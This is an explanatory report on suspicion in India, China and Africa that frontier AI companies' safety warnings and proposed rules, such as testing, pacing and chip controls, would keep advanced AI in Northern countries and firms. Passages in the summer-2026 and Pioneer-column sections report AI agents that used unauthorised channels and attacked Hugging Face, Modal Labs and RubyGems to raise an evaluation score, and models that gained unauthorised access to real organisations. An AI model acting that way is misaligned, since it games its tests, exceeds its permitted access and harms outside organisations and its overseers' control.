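# Global South suspicion that AI safety warnings are a bid to keep frontier AI in Northern countries and firms

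## The warnings, the proposed rules and who backs them

Since 2023, the heads of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have said publicly that AI could kill all or most people. Several now also want laws on how companies may build such systems. Some people in parts of Africa, Asia and Latin America suspect that these warnings help a few rich countries, and a few of their firms, keep the best AI for themselves. This report calls that suspicion the confinement claim. In its general form, the claim is that safety warnings and guardrails (rules or commitments that limit how firms build, test, release or share the most advanced AI) keep that technology in Northern countries and firms. Proponents of the claim gained new material in September 2026, when the chief executive of one leading company asked the industry to slow down and, in the same essay, asked the United States to keep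 withholding chips from China.

### Terms, and where China stands

The Global South is a political label for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. It has no official membership list and only loosely follows geography, since it includes India, which is north of the equator, and excludes Australia, which is south of it. In arguments about AI, "the North" mostly means the United States, where most frontier AI companies are based.

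Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the set changes with each round of releases. Compute is the chips and processing that a developer needs to train and run a model. Models have tended to become more capable as developers train them with more compute, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. A country without advanced chips will therefore struggle to reach the frontier, and a government can stop chips at a border because they are physical goods from a handful of makers. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and adapt. Users of a closed model depend on the developer's service, which the developer or its government can switch off.

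China does not fit either side of the North–South divide. Its leaders claim a place in the South, and Xi Jinping has called for a framework for governing AI among Southern countries while presenting China as a pioneer of open-source AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). But Chinese firms also build models at or near the frontier. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and the best Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. A restriction on China therefore targets a state that claims to speak for developing countries, but it does so because China is strong in AI, whereas Bolivia and Kenya have no frontier developers to restrict.

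### From one sentence to a plan

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the first of the disputed texts, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did hundreds of academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research. The statement proposed no laws or restrictions, but it showed that people building the technology were willing to say publicly that it might end humanity.

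Specific rules came later. Amodei proposed the fullest set in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026 and mainly about American policy. Until then Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws, such as California's SB 53, arguing that nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take and early rules might miss them. Amodei now thought there was evidence of what the dangers were. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how serious a threat frontier systems could pose to computer security.

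Amodei based his proposal on aircraft regulation. A qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to guard their model weights against theft and report serious incidents promptly. Amodei acknowledged that the most powerful systems might one day be more like nuclear material than aircraft, and that harsher measures might then be necessary.

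The last part of the June essay bears most directly on the claim that safety warnings are a bid to keep frontier AI in the North. Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that would coordinate safety rules, defend its members, spread the economic benefits among them and control the supply of chips and chipmaking machines. He first writes that members would share the supply chain while "denying it to those outside it", but a few lines later they deny it "to adversaries". The difference matters little for China, but it would determine whether a country that is neither a member nor an adversary, which describes much of the South, could buy chips. Amodei would start with like-minded democracies, then admit others that meet the coalition's standards, and ideally end with the whole world inside. He mentions developing countries when discussing the sharing of benefits, as places that coordinated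 deployment could help.

### The summer of 2026

The speed of AI progress and a break-in led Amodei to shift from testing to slowing down. He attributed the speed mainly to AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had got out of control during a cybersecurity evaluation. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that the agents used communication channels without permission. They also attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and Modal Labs, a cloud-computing firm. They were trying to get a higher score on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its model training. The damage was slight, but Amodei worried that a more capable swarm with the same disposition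 could do something similar. He noted that milder incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

Staff at AI companies were also growing alarmed. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned publicly, and Joe Benton, who had left one of the company's safety teams, wrote that humanity "may not survive this transition" (Associated Press, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, 2026).

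Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He used "pacing" to mean slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, and he ruled out a halt to training. His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators employee-like access, so that they could check training methods as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This step may need waivers from the US government, because competitors who agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. Third, the United States and other democracies would seek coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

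In his most concrete warning, Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would fall well short of extinction, but he feared worse would follow as capabilities grew.

### What the September essay asks about China

Amodei was open about wanting the United States to stay ahead. He wrote that pacing could give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He agreed with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critique of Amodei's essay, quotes his reasons: projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run the safety risks that American firms were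 trying to prevent, and even if they escaped those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones.

Amodei asked policymakers to refuse to sell China advanced AI chips, crack down on smuggling, and stop "unauthorized distillation by companies in authoritarian countries", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. He said democracies should keep a lead "as large as possible", but also that pacing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation.

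These demands are part of how the slowdown is supposed to work. Amodei argued, as Bauschard reports, that democracies can slow down only by the length of American companies' lead. If American firms are six months ahead, they can devote up to six months to safety before a Chinese project catches up. If chip controls stretch the lead to a year, they can devote up to a year. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but in a July post he had written that distillation could bring Chinese developers to within "a few months" of the American frontier, which is too short a lead for even a one-year delay. A delay that long would require a wider lead or an agreement with Beijing, and he asked for both.

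Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks whether the lead would be in model benchmarks, factories, drones or energy. He also points out that Amodei fears AI may escape human control, yet treats it as an obedient tool of the state when discussing China. An overwhelming American advantage might also make Beijing think it was running out of time to act, and so provoke the conflict the advantage was meant to deter. These objections show how much of the case for withholding chips rests on a military forecast, not that Amodei's fear is a pretext. Someone could reject the forecast and still accept everything Amodei wrote about the Hugging Face attack.

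Amodei's position on open-weight models, which many developers outside the big companies rely on, is milder than his critics sometimes suggest. In the July post he denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on them and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He objected instead to chip sales and distillation, and argued that China "cannot build more powerful models than the US without US chips".

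### Who agreed and who did not

Within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised outside evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the right path, with details still to work out. He connected it to his proposal for an industry-wide standards body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

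Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, backed embedded evaluators and "deliberate pacing" on the condition that a handful of companies not end up in control of the oversight. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide slowdown. He argued that companies already have strong reasons to make their systems safe, and cited Meta's decision to delay an AI agent over safety concerns without demanding that rivals do the same. The Indian Express reported both positions, along with President Donald Trump's dismissal of the idea that AI would take over. "The whole thing is a hoax," he told a technology summit by telephone. He had already described the calls for a slowdown as a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

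From outside the United States, the quarrel between Trump and Amodei looks narrow, because they disagree about how fast to develop AI but agree that China must not catch up. Amodei favors stricter chip controls than Trump, who has kept controls on the most advanced chips but has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200, a less advanced processor.

Some of the refusals softened within weeks. On 29 September Trump and six executives, including Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg, signed a one-page White House accord on what Trump now wanted officials to call "super intelligence". Nadella attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said at the ceremony, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. The voluntary accord commits companies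 to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a supervising committee of the board. None of these limits the pace of AI development, so Trump's and Zuckerberg's signatures are evidence only of support for audits.

Amodei went further on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for legislation. The law would apply to frontier companies but not smaller ones. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as releases, and a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* also reports that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds to compute caps for governing pace, and now wants limits on China's remote use of data centres alongside the chip controls. Anthropic meanwhile delayed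 training its next model by at least six weeks, a real sacrifice, though small compared with the year or two he had hoped to gain.

### Intent and effect

Some people who suspect these proposals hold the intent version of the confinement claim, in which the purpose is exclusion and safety is a pretext. China's state-run *Global Times* made this accusation the day after the September essay, calling the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has made a domestic version of the charge, accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture by scaring the public into rules that serve the leading firms. Judging whether commercial interest drives the warnings requires evidence of motive.

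The effect version holds that the result is exclusion, whatever anyone intended. Kumari (2026) comes close to this view in *AI slow down*, an article for an Indian business newspaper. Kumari writes that if the United States and China remain dominant at the frontier, their decisions could shape how the rest of the world governs AI, and countries outside the contest could lose influence over the rules. Nadella's condition about oversight reflects a similar worry inside the industry.

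The intent and effect versions of this suspicion can each be true without the other. A rule can shut out poor countries even if the warning behind it was sincere, and a cynical campaign can fail to shut out anyone, for instance because strong open-weight models keep appearing. Exemptions, guaranteed access or a seat on the body that sets the thresholds could answer much of the effect version, but someone who believes the intent version has little reason to trust a redesigned rule from the same people.

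Amodei says openly that he wants to keep China behind, which confirms part of the suspicion that exclusion is intended. Whether his safety reasons are sincere remains in dispute. The June essay states no such aim towards other developing countries. It offers them membership on conditions but leaves unclear what happens to those that decline. Even if a ministry in Accra or Dhaka trusted Amodei, it would not know whether his coalition would sell it chips.

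## The case that safety rules would keep frontier AI in the North

People who make the confinement claim seldom set it out in steps. They tend to use an image, such as a ladder or a private club, or remark on convenient timing. The argument has five premises when its Indian, Chinese and academic versions are combined.

1. The companies at the frontier got there under almost no binding rules. On its own this is evidence of neither a purpose nor an effect, but it makes their later request for rules look unfair.
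2. Those companies want binding rules now that they hold a lead. This supports the intent version.
3. Compliance would cost latecomers more than it costs the leaders. This supports only the effect version, because the costs would be the same whatever anyone intended.
4. One government, or a few bodies that it approves, would decide which models pass. This too supports only the effect version.
5. The people proposing the rules say that they want to preserve a lead. This supports the intent version, and the effect version as well if their plan works.

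Proponents of this argument conclude that safety rules would keep frontier AI with the countries and firms that already have it. Some add that this is the purpose of the rules.

The claim that the leaders built frontier AI without binding rules is roughly true. By Amodei's account, the transparency laws that Anthropic supported before June 2026 required developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests, but not to pass any tests.

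The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei has another explanation. In the September essay he wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. As models become more capable, safety rules become more useful and a lead becomes more valuable, so companies would ask for rules at about the same time whether they cared about safety or advantage.

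The wish to preserve a lead is the best documented of the five premises. Amodei titled the last part of his June essay "Securing leadership by democracies". In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic says the task now is largely to avoid squandering America's advantage. Amodei wrote that the chip and distillation measures in the September essay could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", and Global Times quoted the line the next day.

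All of these passages, however, are about China or authoritarian governments, so the argument needs a further step to apply to countries such as Ghana or Bangladesh. Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies comes closest to providing one. Under the plan, the coalition should make membership attractive and "the costs of remaining outside it clear". This would put pressure on outsiders to join and meet the coalition's standards rather than keep them out, and Amodei adds that each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. A government that dislikes the standards may still find it hard to distinguish this pressure from exclusion.

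### Where the ladder comes from

The image of the ladder comes from a nineteenth-century dispute about tariffs. In *The National System of Political Economy* (1841), List argued that Germany needed a common trade policy towards foreigners to reach the level of industry that other nations had reached through such policies. Britain was by then recommending free trade to others, after protecting its own manufacturers for more than a century. According to *Kicking Away the Ladder* (Chang, 2002), List compared this to a man who climbs a ladder to the top and then tries to kick it away.

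Ha-Joon Chang, an economist at Cambridge, turned List's remark into a general history. Henry VII taxed exports of raw wool and poached skilled workers from the Low Countries to build up English cloth-making. From 1721 until about 1860 Britain protected its industries far more heavily than France did. The United States was the most protected economy in the world between its Civil War and the Second World War. Switzerland had no patent law until 1907, so its firms could copy foreign inventions. Chang complained that these countries, once rich, pressed free trade and strong patents on poor ones. He noted that average growth in income per head in developing countries fell from 3 per cent a year in 1960–80 to 1.5 per cent over the next two decades, when that pressure was increasing.

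The comparison with AI is imperfect, because Britain told others to do without state intervention and Amodei is asking for more of it. Chang's argument about institutions fits better. Britain in 1820 was somewhat more developed than India was when he was writing, yet it had no central bank, no income tax and hardly any labour law. Rich countries took decades or generations to build such institutions, and Chang warned against demanding them of poor countries too quickly. A body of auditors able to inspect a frontier model is an institution of this kind, and so is a data centre that can keep out foreign spies.

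Chang wavers on whether rich countries mean to hold poor countries back. He concludes that rich countries "are trying to kick away the ladder", but he also says that the people who advise poor countries believe completely in the policies they recommend. He ends by regretting that rich countries cannot see how much they too would gain from a different policy. If the advisers are sincere, their advice holds poor countries back without anyone having planned it.

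Some economic historians reject the story altogether. In a review that shares the title of Chang's book, *Kicking Away the Ladder*, Irwin (2004) objected that Chang had mistaken correlation for cause. The United States had high literacy, secure property rights and a huge internal market, and might have grown rich in spite of its tariffs. Chang had also looked only at countries that succeeded, which Irwin likened to studying smoking only among people who lived long lives. Irwin also thought Chang exaggerated how much trade rules restrict poor countries, since the main trade treaty lets governments promote selected industries.

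Both objections apply to AI. American firms had capital, chips and engineers as well as freedom from regulation, so the lack of rules may have played only a small part in their rise. And the comparison fails for any developing country that remains free to build AI as the leaders did.

### An Indian reply to Amodei

Rohit Saxena and Nidhi Singh, researchers at the Foundation for Advancing Science and Technology in India, published "Kicking down the AI ladder" in The New Indian Express in June 2026, in reply to Amodei's essay of that month. They compare AI rules to the 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which they say entrenched the privileges of the states that already had the bomb.

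Saxena and Singh begin by arguing that those who call most loudly for restraint built their systems without it and will go on benefiting. They write that the conversation is "conveniently" moving towards guardrails and cooperation as the American lead hardens, and remark that the warning comes as Anthropic seeks a trillion-dollar stock-market valuation. These two comments are the closest they come to alleging a plan. They say the proposals resemble regulatory capture, but most of their argument is about what the rules would do.

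Saxena and Singh worry most about certification. Amodei proposes that either a government agency or private bodies "authorized and inspected by the government" test frontier models. Saxena and Singh argue that because this is the American government, Washington would gain influence over which AI systems the rest of the world can use. They describe Anthropic's withdrawal of its Fable 5 model from users outside the United States, under a US export-control directive, as an effective veto. The episode supports their fear of dependence more than their objection to testing, because Washington restricted access without Amodei's testing law. Such a law would give Washington another way to restrict American models, but it would not obviously give it control over a model that an Indian company built and released at home, unless India had joined the coalition and adopted its standards.

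Saxena and Singh see the coalition itself as a more palatable version of the chip export controls. As evidence, they say India already faces quotas and licences for Nvidia's H100 and A100 chips under the US "AI diffusion framework". This was out of date when they wrote it. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) recounts that the US Commerce Department issued the framework in January 2025 and announced within four months that it would rescind it. The framework still shows what American officials were prepared to consider. It would have given trusted allies easy access to chips, denied access to countries of concern, and set quotas for the countries in between, including India. Amodei's coalition would face the same decision about those countries.

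They also ask where a global AI rule would get its democratic authority, and fear that private companies will take over the work of public bodies. That fear has some basis, because Amodei's plan lets private evaluators test models. But the government would authorise and inspect the evaluators, and would itself decide whether to block a model.

Another objection is to the choice of dangers. Saxena and Singh think the largest risk is lost jobs, which is not one of the four grounds on which Amodei would let the government block a model. They say he leaves job losses to voluntary corporate measures, but his June essay proposes wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and, if the losses last, income support paid for by taxes on AI companies or on capital gains. He was writing mainly about American policy, though. American taxes would support American workers, so a call-centre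 worker in Bengaluru who lost a job to an American model would get nothing. Saxena and Singh are therefore right that the plan is inadequate for countries without strong safety nets.

Even so, Saxena and Singh want India to earn a say in global rules, not reject them. They believe it did this in nuclear trade by building its own capability over decades of being denied technology. They consider complete autonomy in AI unlikely and recommend "indispensability" instead. AI depends on a series of bottlenecks controlled by different parties, and they think India should aim to control some of them. Their suggestions include chip design; small language models for farming, health care and government, which others would have to work with on India's terms; and a few bets on future hardware such as photonics, or computing with light. Other countries would then need something from India and have a reason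 not to cut it off, though none of this would put India at the frontier.

Saxena and Singh expect Amodei's rhetoric to defeat his purpose. In arguing for democratic leadership, he compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. They think people in countries that are behind will respond by wanting sovereign AI more than regulation, which seems reasonable if those people believe him.

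### Support for a slowdown, with conditions

Other Indian commentary shares the worry about exclusion but is less distrustful. In September, an explainer in the business newspaper Mint found "substance" in the claim that regulation could raise barriers for young start-ups. Countries behind the United States and China, such as India, might then have to rely on foreign platforms, which Mint says could be a major win for the United States. The newspaper takes no side on whether the safety warnings are sincere. It cites Rahm Emanuel, once Barack Obama's chief of staff, who asked whether big companies wanted government intervention to stifle competition, but it also notes that AI researchers in China have raised similar concerns about speed.

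Mint also argues that a slowdown in the United States may not directly affect India unless it leads to tighter restrictions on access to AI, and that India could use the slowdown to offer an alternative to the global platforms. India's $1.2 billion AI Mission is moving slowly, so the country may not be able to use the time well. Still, a rule that holds back only the leaders gives everyone else a chance to catch up, which is nearly the opposite of keeping frontier AI in the North. The measures that could hold others back are the ones Amodei attaches to the slowdown, mainly chip controls and a crackdown on distillation.

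Mithun MK, a columnist for *The Pioneer*, another Indian newspaper, supports a pause outright. The leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, met in New Delhi around the time Amodei published his September essay. Their declaration covered access, safety and digital skills but proposed no restraint on frontier development. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, MK (2026) calls this a missed opportunity for India, the host.

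MK doubts the predictions of human extinction and thinks no government should base policy on one researcher's worst case. The case for a pause rests instead on failures that have already happened. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, which distributes software packages, two months before they attacked Hugging Face.

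MK proposes a temporary pause, with outside evaluators inside the companies, agreed capability thresholds and a fixed review date. India would open talks on it with the United States and China. MK supports the pause only if American and Chinese companies cannot use it to preserve their lead, and so wants India to press also for broader access to AI, computing power for public purposes and models that work in local languages. Without these, MK writes, a pause "would merely freeze the existing hierarchy".

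MK counts Chinese companies among those with a lead to protect, although Xi Jinping had proposed cooperation on open-source AI at the same summit. The column shows that someone can worry that frontier AI will be confined to a few countries and firms and still take the safety warnings seriously. MK's conditions are things Washington and Beijing could grant or refuse in a negotiation, whereas an accusation of bad faith would leave them much less to bargain over.

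### Compute thresholds as a barrier

Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, come to the confinement claim from a different direction. Their main concern is whether American controls prevent the military and criminal use of AI, and they think the controls do this badly. By "LLM mirage" they mean the assumption that an AI system's danger depends mostly on how much computing power went into building it, so that restricting computing power is enough to prevent misuse. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of system behind Claude and ChatGPT.)

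One explanation for why policymakers came to use compute as a proxy for danger is that research on scaling laws made it look like the best single predictor of what a model could do. It also suited officials, who already knew how to license and inspect hardware shipments but had no comparable way to measure intent. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of high-end chips according to their processing power and connection speed. President Joe Biden later signed an executive order that set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training computation for models that might threaten national security. The diffusion framework then extended controls to trained model weights as well as chips. Officials justified these measures by citing risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but the rules applied according to an amount of hardware or computation.

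Many dangerous systems need far less computing power. Gupta and Reddie report that the Ukrainian military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest LLMs and runs them on processors roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. Chinese firms trained DeepSeek-R1 and Hunyuan-Large, both state-of-the-art at the time, on chips that complied with the export controls.

Gupta and Reddie argue that compute thresholds miss such systems and have the effect of rationing access by wealth. Large companies can pay for secure facilities, reports and the staff time that evaluators need, but small laboratories often cannot. Large companies also control much of what evaluators see, which gives them influence over which risks receive attention.

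Gupta and Reddie explain what happens to developing countries through securitisation, a term from international relations for presenting an issue as a threat to survival, which justifies extraordinary measures that people might otherwise reject. They think Northern institutions have done this with AI by defining safety in terms of existential risk and parity at the frontier. The resulting policy tries to make the world secure by keeping computing power scarce. For the Global South, they write, this safety amounts to "enforced technological underdevelopment". Local developers face a barrier to entry, and their countries end up renting software and infrastructure from Northern companies.

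The effect version doesn't explain how an honest warning could help to exclude people, but securitisation does. An official who believes that AI could kill everyone may accept a chip quota for India without much thought about what Indians would lose.

The evidence for underdevelopment is thin. Gupta and Reddie devote a few paragraphs to it and do not identify a laboratory in the South that a threshold has stopped. They also treat export quotas and testing thresholds as if they had the same effect. A quota limits how many chips a country can buy, so it can directly affect universities and start-ups there. A testing threshold applies only to models trained with an enormous amount of computation. The term "underdevelopment" therefore fits what a tight quota might cause better than it fits a test that almost no developer in the South would have to take, at least until one came close to the frontier.

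This claim is also in tension with their other findings, because if Chinese firms could build state-of-the-art models on permitted chips, hardware controls do not enforce underdevelopment everywhere. The claims may be compatible, since working around a shortage takes money and experienced engineers, which China has in quantity and most developing countries do not. Broad controls might then do the most harm to countries that the US government had no particular wish to restrain.

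Gupta and Reddie propose shifting the focus from compute to a definition of weaponisation based on what people intend to do with a system or what it can demonstrably do. Regularly updated tests would measure this. Amodei has recently favoured capability thresholds over compute caps, which brings him somewhat closer to their position on testing, but he still wants to tighten the chip controls.

### China's reading

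Chinese state media mostly make the claim about the intent behind safety warnings. According to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War' tactic* (2026), a *Global Times* editorial called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" against China, hidden behind a seemingly rational concern with safety. *China Daily* called the American executives' support for one another a "coordinated play". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the three aims the newspaper attributed to them: to blunt China's advance, to win favourable policy at home and to keep investors enthusiastic.

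*Global Times* and *China Daily* both belong to the Chinese state, and China competes with the companies they accuse. Their editors also choose which scholars to quote, so agreement among those scholars is weak evidence of what Chinese experts in general think. The arguments may still be right, but they need support from evidence that others can check.

The charge of coordination is weak. OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가*, a South Korean analysis, points out that Altman and Musk publicly supported a slower pace, but that neither said he supported the measures against China.

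The scholars argue more carefully than the editorials do. In Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, sees the slowdown as a way for front-runners to convert a short-term lead into "lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University says in the same article that established companies could absorb the cost of tests and audits while later entrants would struggle, so the rules would slow competitors more than leaders. Ten days later, Li Yang made a similar argument in China Daily's *Silicon Valley risks spurring AI on with no rein in sight* (2026), warning that a handful of companies could control both the technology and its standards. These are claims about effects, and they closely match what Gupta and Reddie say about American laboratories too small to afford compliance.

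Other scholars focus on motive. Xiao Qian, a vice dean at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, told Global Times that Chinese open-source models threaten Anthropic's business and that Amodei wants restrictions to protect it. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, argued that AI companies gain from making the technology seem dangerous, because a company has more influence and a higher valuation once a government sees it as strategic infrastructure. Liu still thought people should take the long-term risks seriously, and wanted safety rules that were not entirely zero-sum.

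Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed to a contradiction between Amodei's hope for China's cooperation and his wish to slow China down. Even if Amodei is sincere, Beijing has little reason to help with a slowdown that its negotiators expect to leave it further behind.

Only some of the Chinese criticism concerns developing countries as a group. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) reports that Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, believes AI governance should not lock in existing advantages or constrain other countries' development. Most of the other complaints are about restrictions on China, and a deal to lift those would not necessarily help developing countries such as Kenya.

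The Chinese accounts also differ from the Indian ones on whether exclusion works. China Daily said chip curbs had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. Wang Peng, of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Global Times that nobody can exclude China any longer. The newspaper cited a Hugging Face report that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from the platform, more than American models. Developers had also made more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models.

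If these accounts are right, Amodei wants to confine frontier AI but is failing. That would support the suspicion about intent, at least regarding China, but weaken the suspicion about effect for almost everyone. A developer in Nairobi can download Qwen regardless of Anthropic's views, as long as Chinese companies keep releasing their weights.

Chinese officials do not dismiss the dangers of AI either. On the day of the *China Daily* editorial, China's standards administration released an updated AI safety framework, which it had drafted under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework refers to a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI. This is also one of Amodei's main worries. The framework also calls for vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction could exceed human control. In China Daily's *AI needs a steering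 wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026), the columnist Zhou Shuchun granted that fears of losing control are "not entirely unfounded", citing the attack on Hugging Face. China Daily's Li Yang even complained that the institutions overseeing the industry are too fragmented and too voluntary, which is an objection to having too few rules.

OhmyNews concludes that Beijing objects less to a limit on the pace of AI development than to American companies writing it. That objection would stand even if the safety warnings were true. Chinese regulators have no reason to help Anthropic protect its market, yet they have written some of the same fears into an official document. This makes it harder to believe that the safety case is only a pretext.

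### What would have to be true

The argument depends on two claims that its proponents mostly assume. The first is that American companies reached the frontier because nobody regulated them. They may instead have reached it because they had chips, money and engineers that few other countries could have matched under any rules. The second is that, without new safety rules, some developing country other than China would train a frontier model in the next few years. If none would, the rules may threaten these countries' access to frontier AI built elsewhere rather than their chance to build it.

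Much would depend on how legislators wrote the rules. A threshold might apply to a Brazilian or Indonesian company when it first tried to compete, or only once it had caught up. Regulators in Washington might or might not accept the results of a test carried out in India. It is also unclear whether a country friendly to Amodei's coalition could buy advanced chips without joining, and whether Chinese companies would go on publishing their models' weights if China signed an agreement to slow down or took the lead.

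The claim that safety rules are intended to keep frontier AI in the North is harder to judge. It depends on whether the leading companies would still ask for these rules if they were behind, and whether they would accept a version that kept the safety tests but gave Southern governments guaranteed access and a share in setting the thresholds. It also depends on whether wanting to stay ahead of China involves any wish to hold back countries such as Ghana.

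## The case that the warnings concern the wrong dangers

Other critics are willing to assume that Amodei means what he says, and some share his fears. They object that the safety agenda focuses on measuring what the most powerful models might do and misses what ordinary AI systems already do in countries with weak institutions.

### Model risk and deployment risk

Liz Orembo, who works for the think tank Research ICT Africa and serves on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, distinguishes two kinds of risk in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026). Model risk comes from what a model can do, such as deceive people, break into computers or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risk comes from how and where people use a system, and includes discrimination, surveillance, failures in local languages and automated decisions that nobody can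 challenge. Orembo calls worries about model risk "legitimate" but thinks most international safety work measures little else, while deployment risk already threatens livelihoods in Africa.

Orembo gives four examples: a credit score that shuts out informal workers, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot realistically refuse, an automated welfare system with no appeal, and a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested. None of these requires a frontier model, and a credit score can be a fairly simple statistical formula.

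The same system can also do more harm in one country than in another. Orembo argues that safety rules tend to assume working courts, a data protection authority with real powers, reliable electricity and journalists who will expose failures. A company that publishes a high error rate may face a fine or a lawsuit where these exist, but publication changes very little where they don't. A successful test in London is therefore weaker evidence for an official in Nairobi than it seems.

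### A model that would pass the tests

A model that mistranslates prescriptions could pass all four of the tests that Amodei proposes, because they cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Orembo reports that the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI has highlighted cases in which machines translated antibiotics as insecticides. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) cites an earlier study of hospital discharge instructions in which ChatGPT and Google Translate did about as well as professional translators in Spanish and Portuguese, but made significantly more clinically important errors in Haitian Creole. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) found much worse results for Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad, where models often invented the entire content of medical conversations.

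In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) tested AI medical advice by writing 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis and putting them to six models in English and Hausa. Tens of millions of people speak Hausa in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. Five of the models were small enough to run offline on ordinary computers, and the sixth was a frontier model from Google. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop treatment. The standard course lasts six months, and stopping early is a major cause of drug resistance.

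Two Hausa speakers independently scored all 128 answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines. They gave 2 points for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong or unintelligible one, and −1 for a harmful one. The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. One of them answered many of the Hausa questions in Swahili, an unrelated language. Two models adapted for medicine did no better than the others. The frontier model's score fell only from 2.00 in English to 1.75 in Hausa, and it gave no harmful answers.

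The study is small and includes only one frontier model. The two raters often disagreed about which answers counted as harmful, so the estimated share of harmful Hausa answers from the small models ranges from 25 to 38 per cent. But both raters found a wide gap between the small models and the frontier one.

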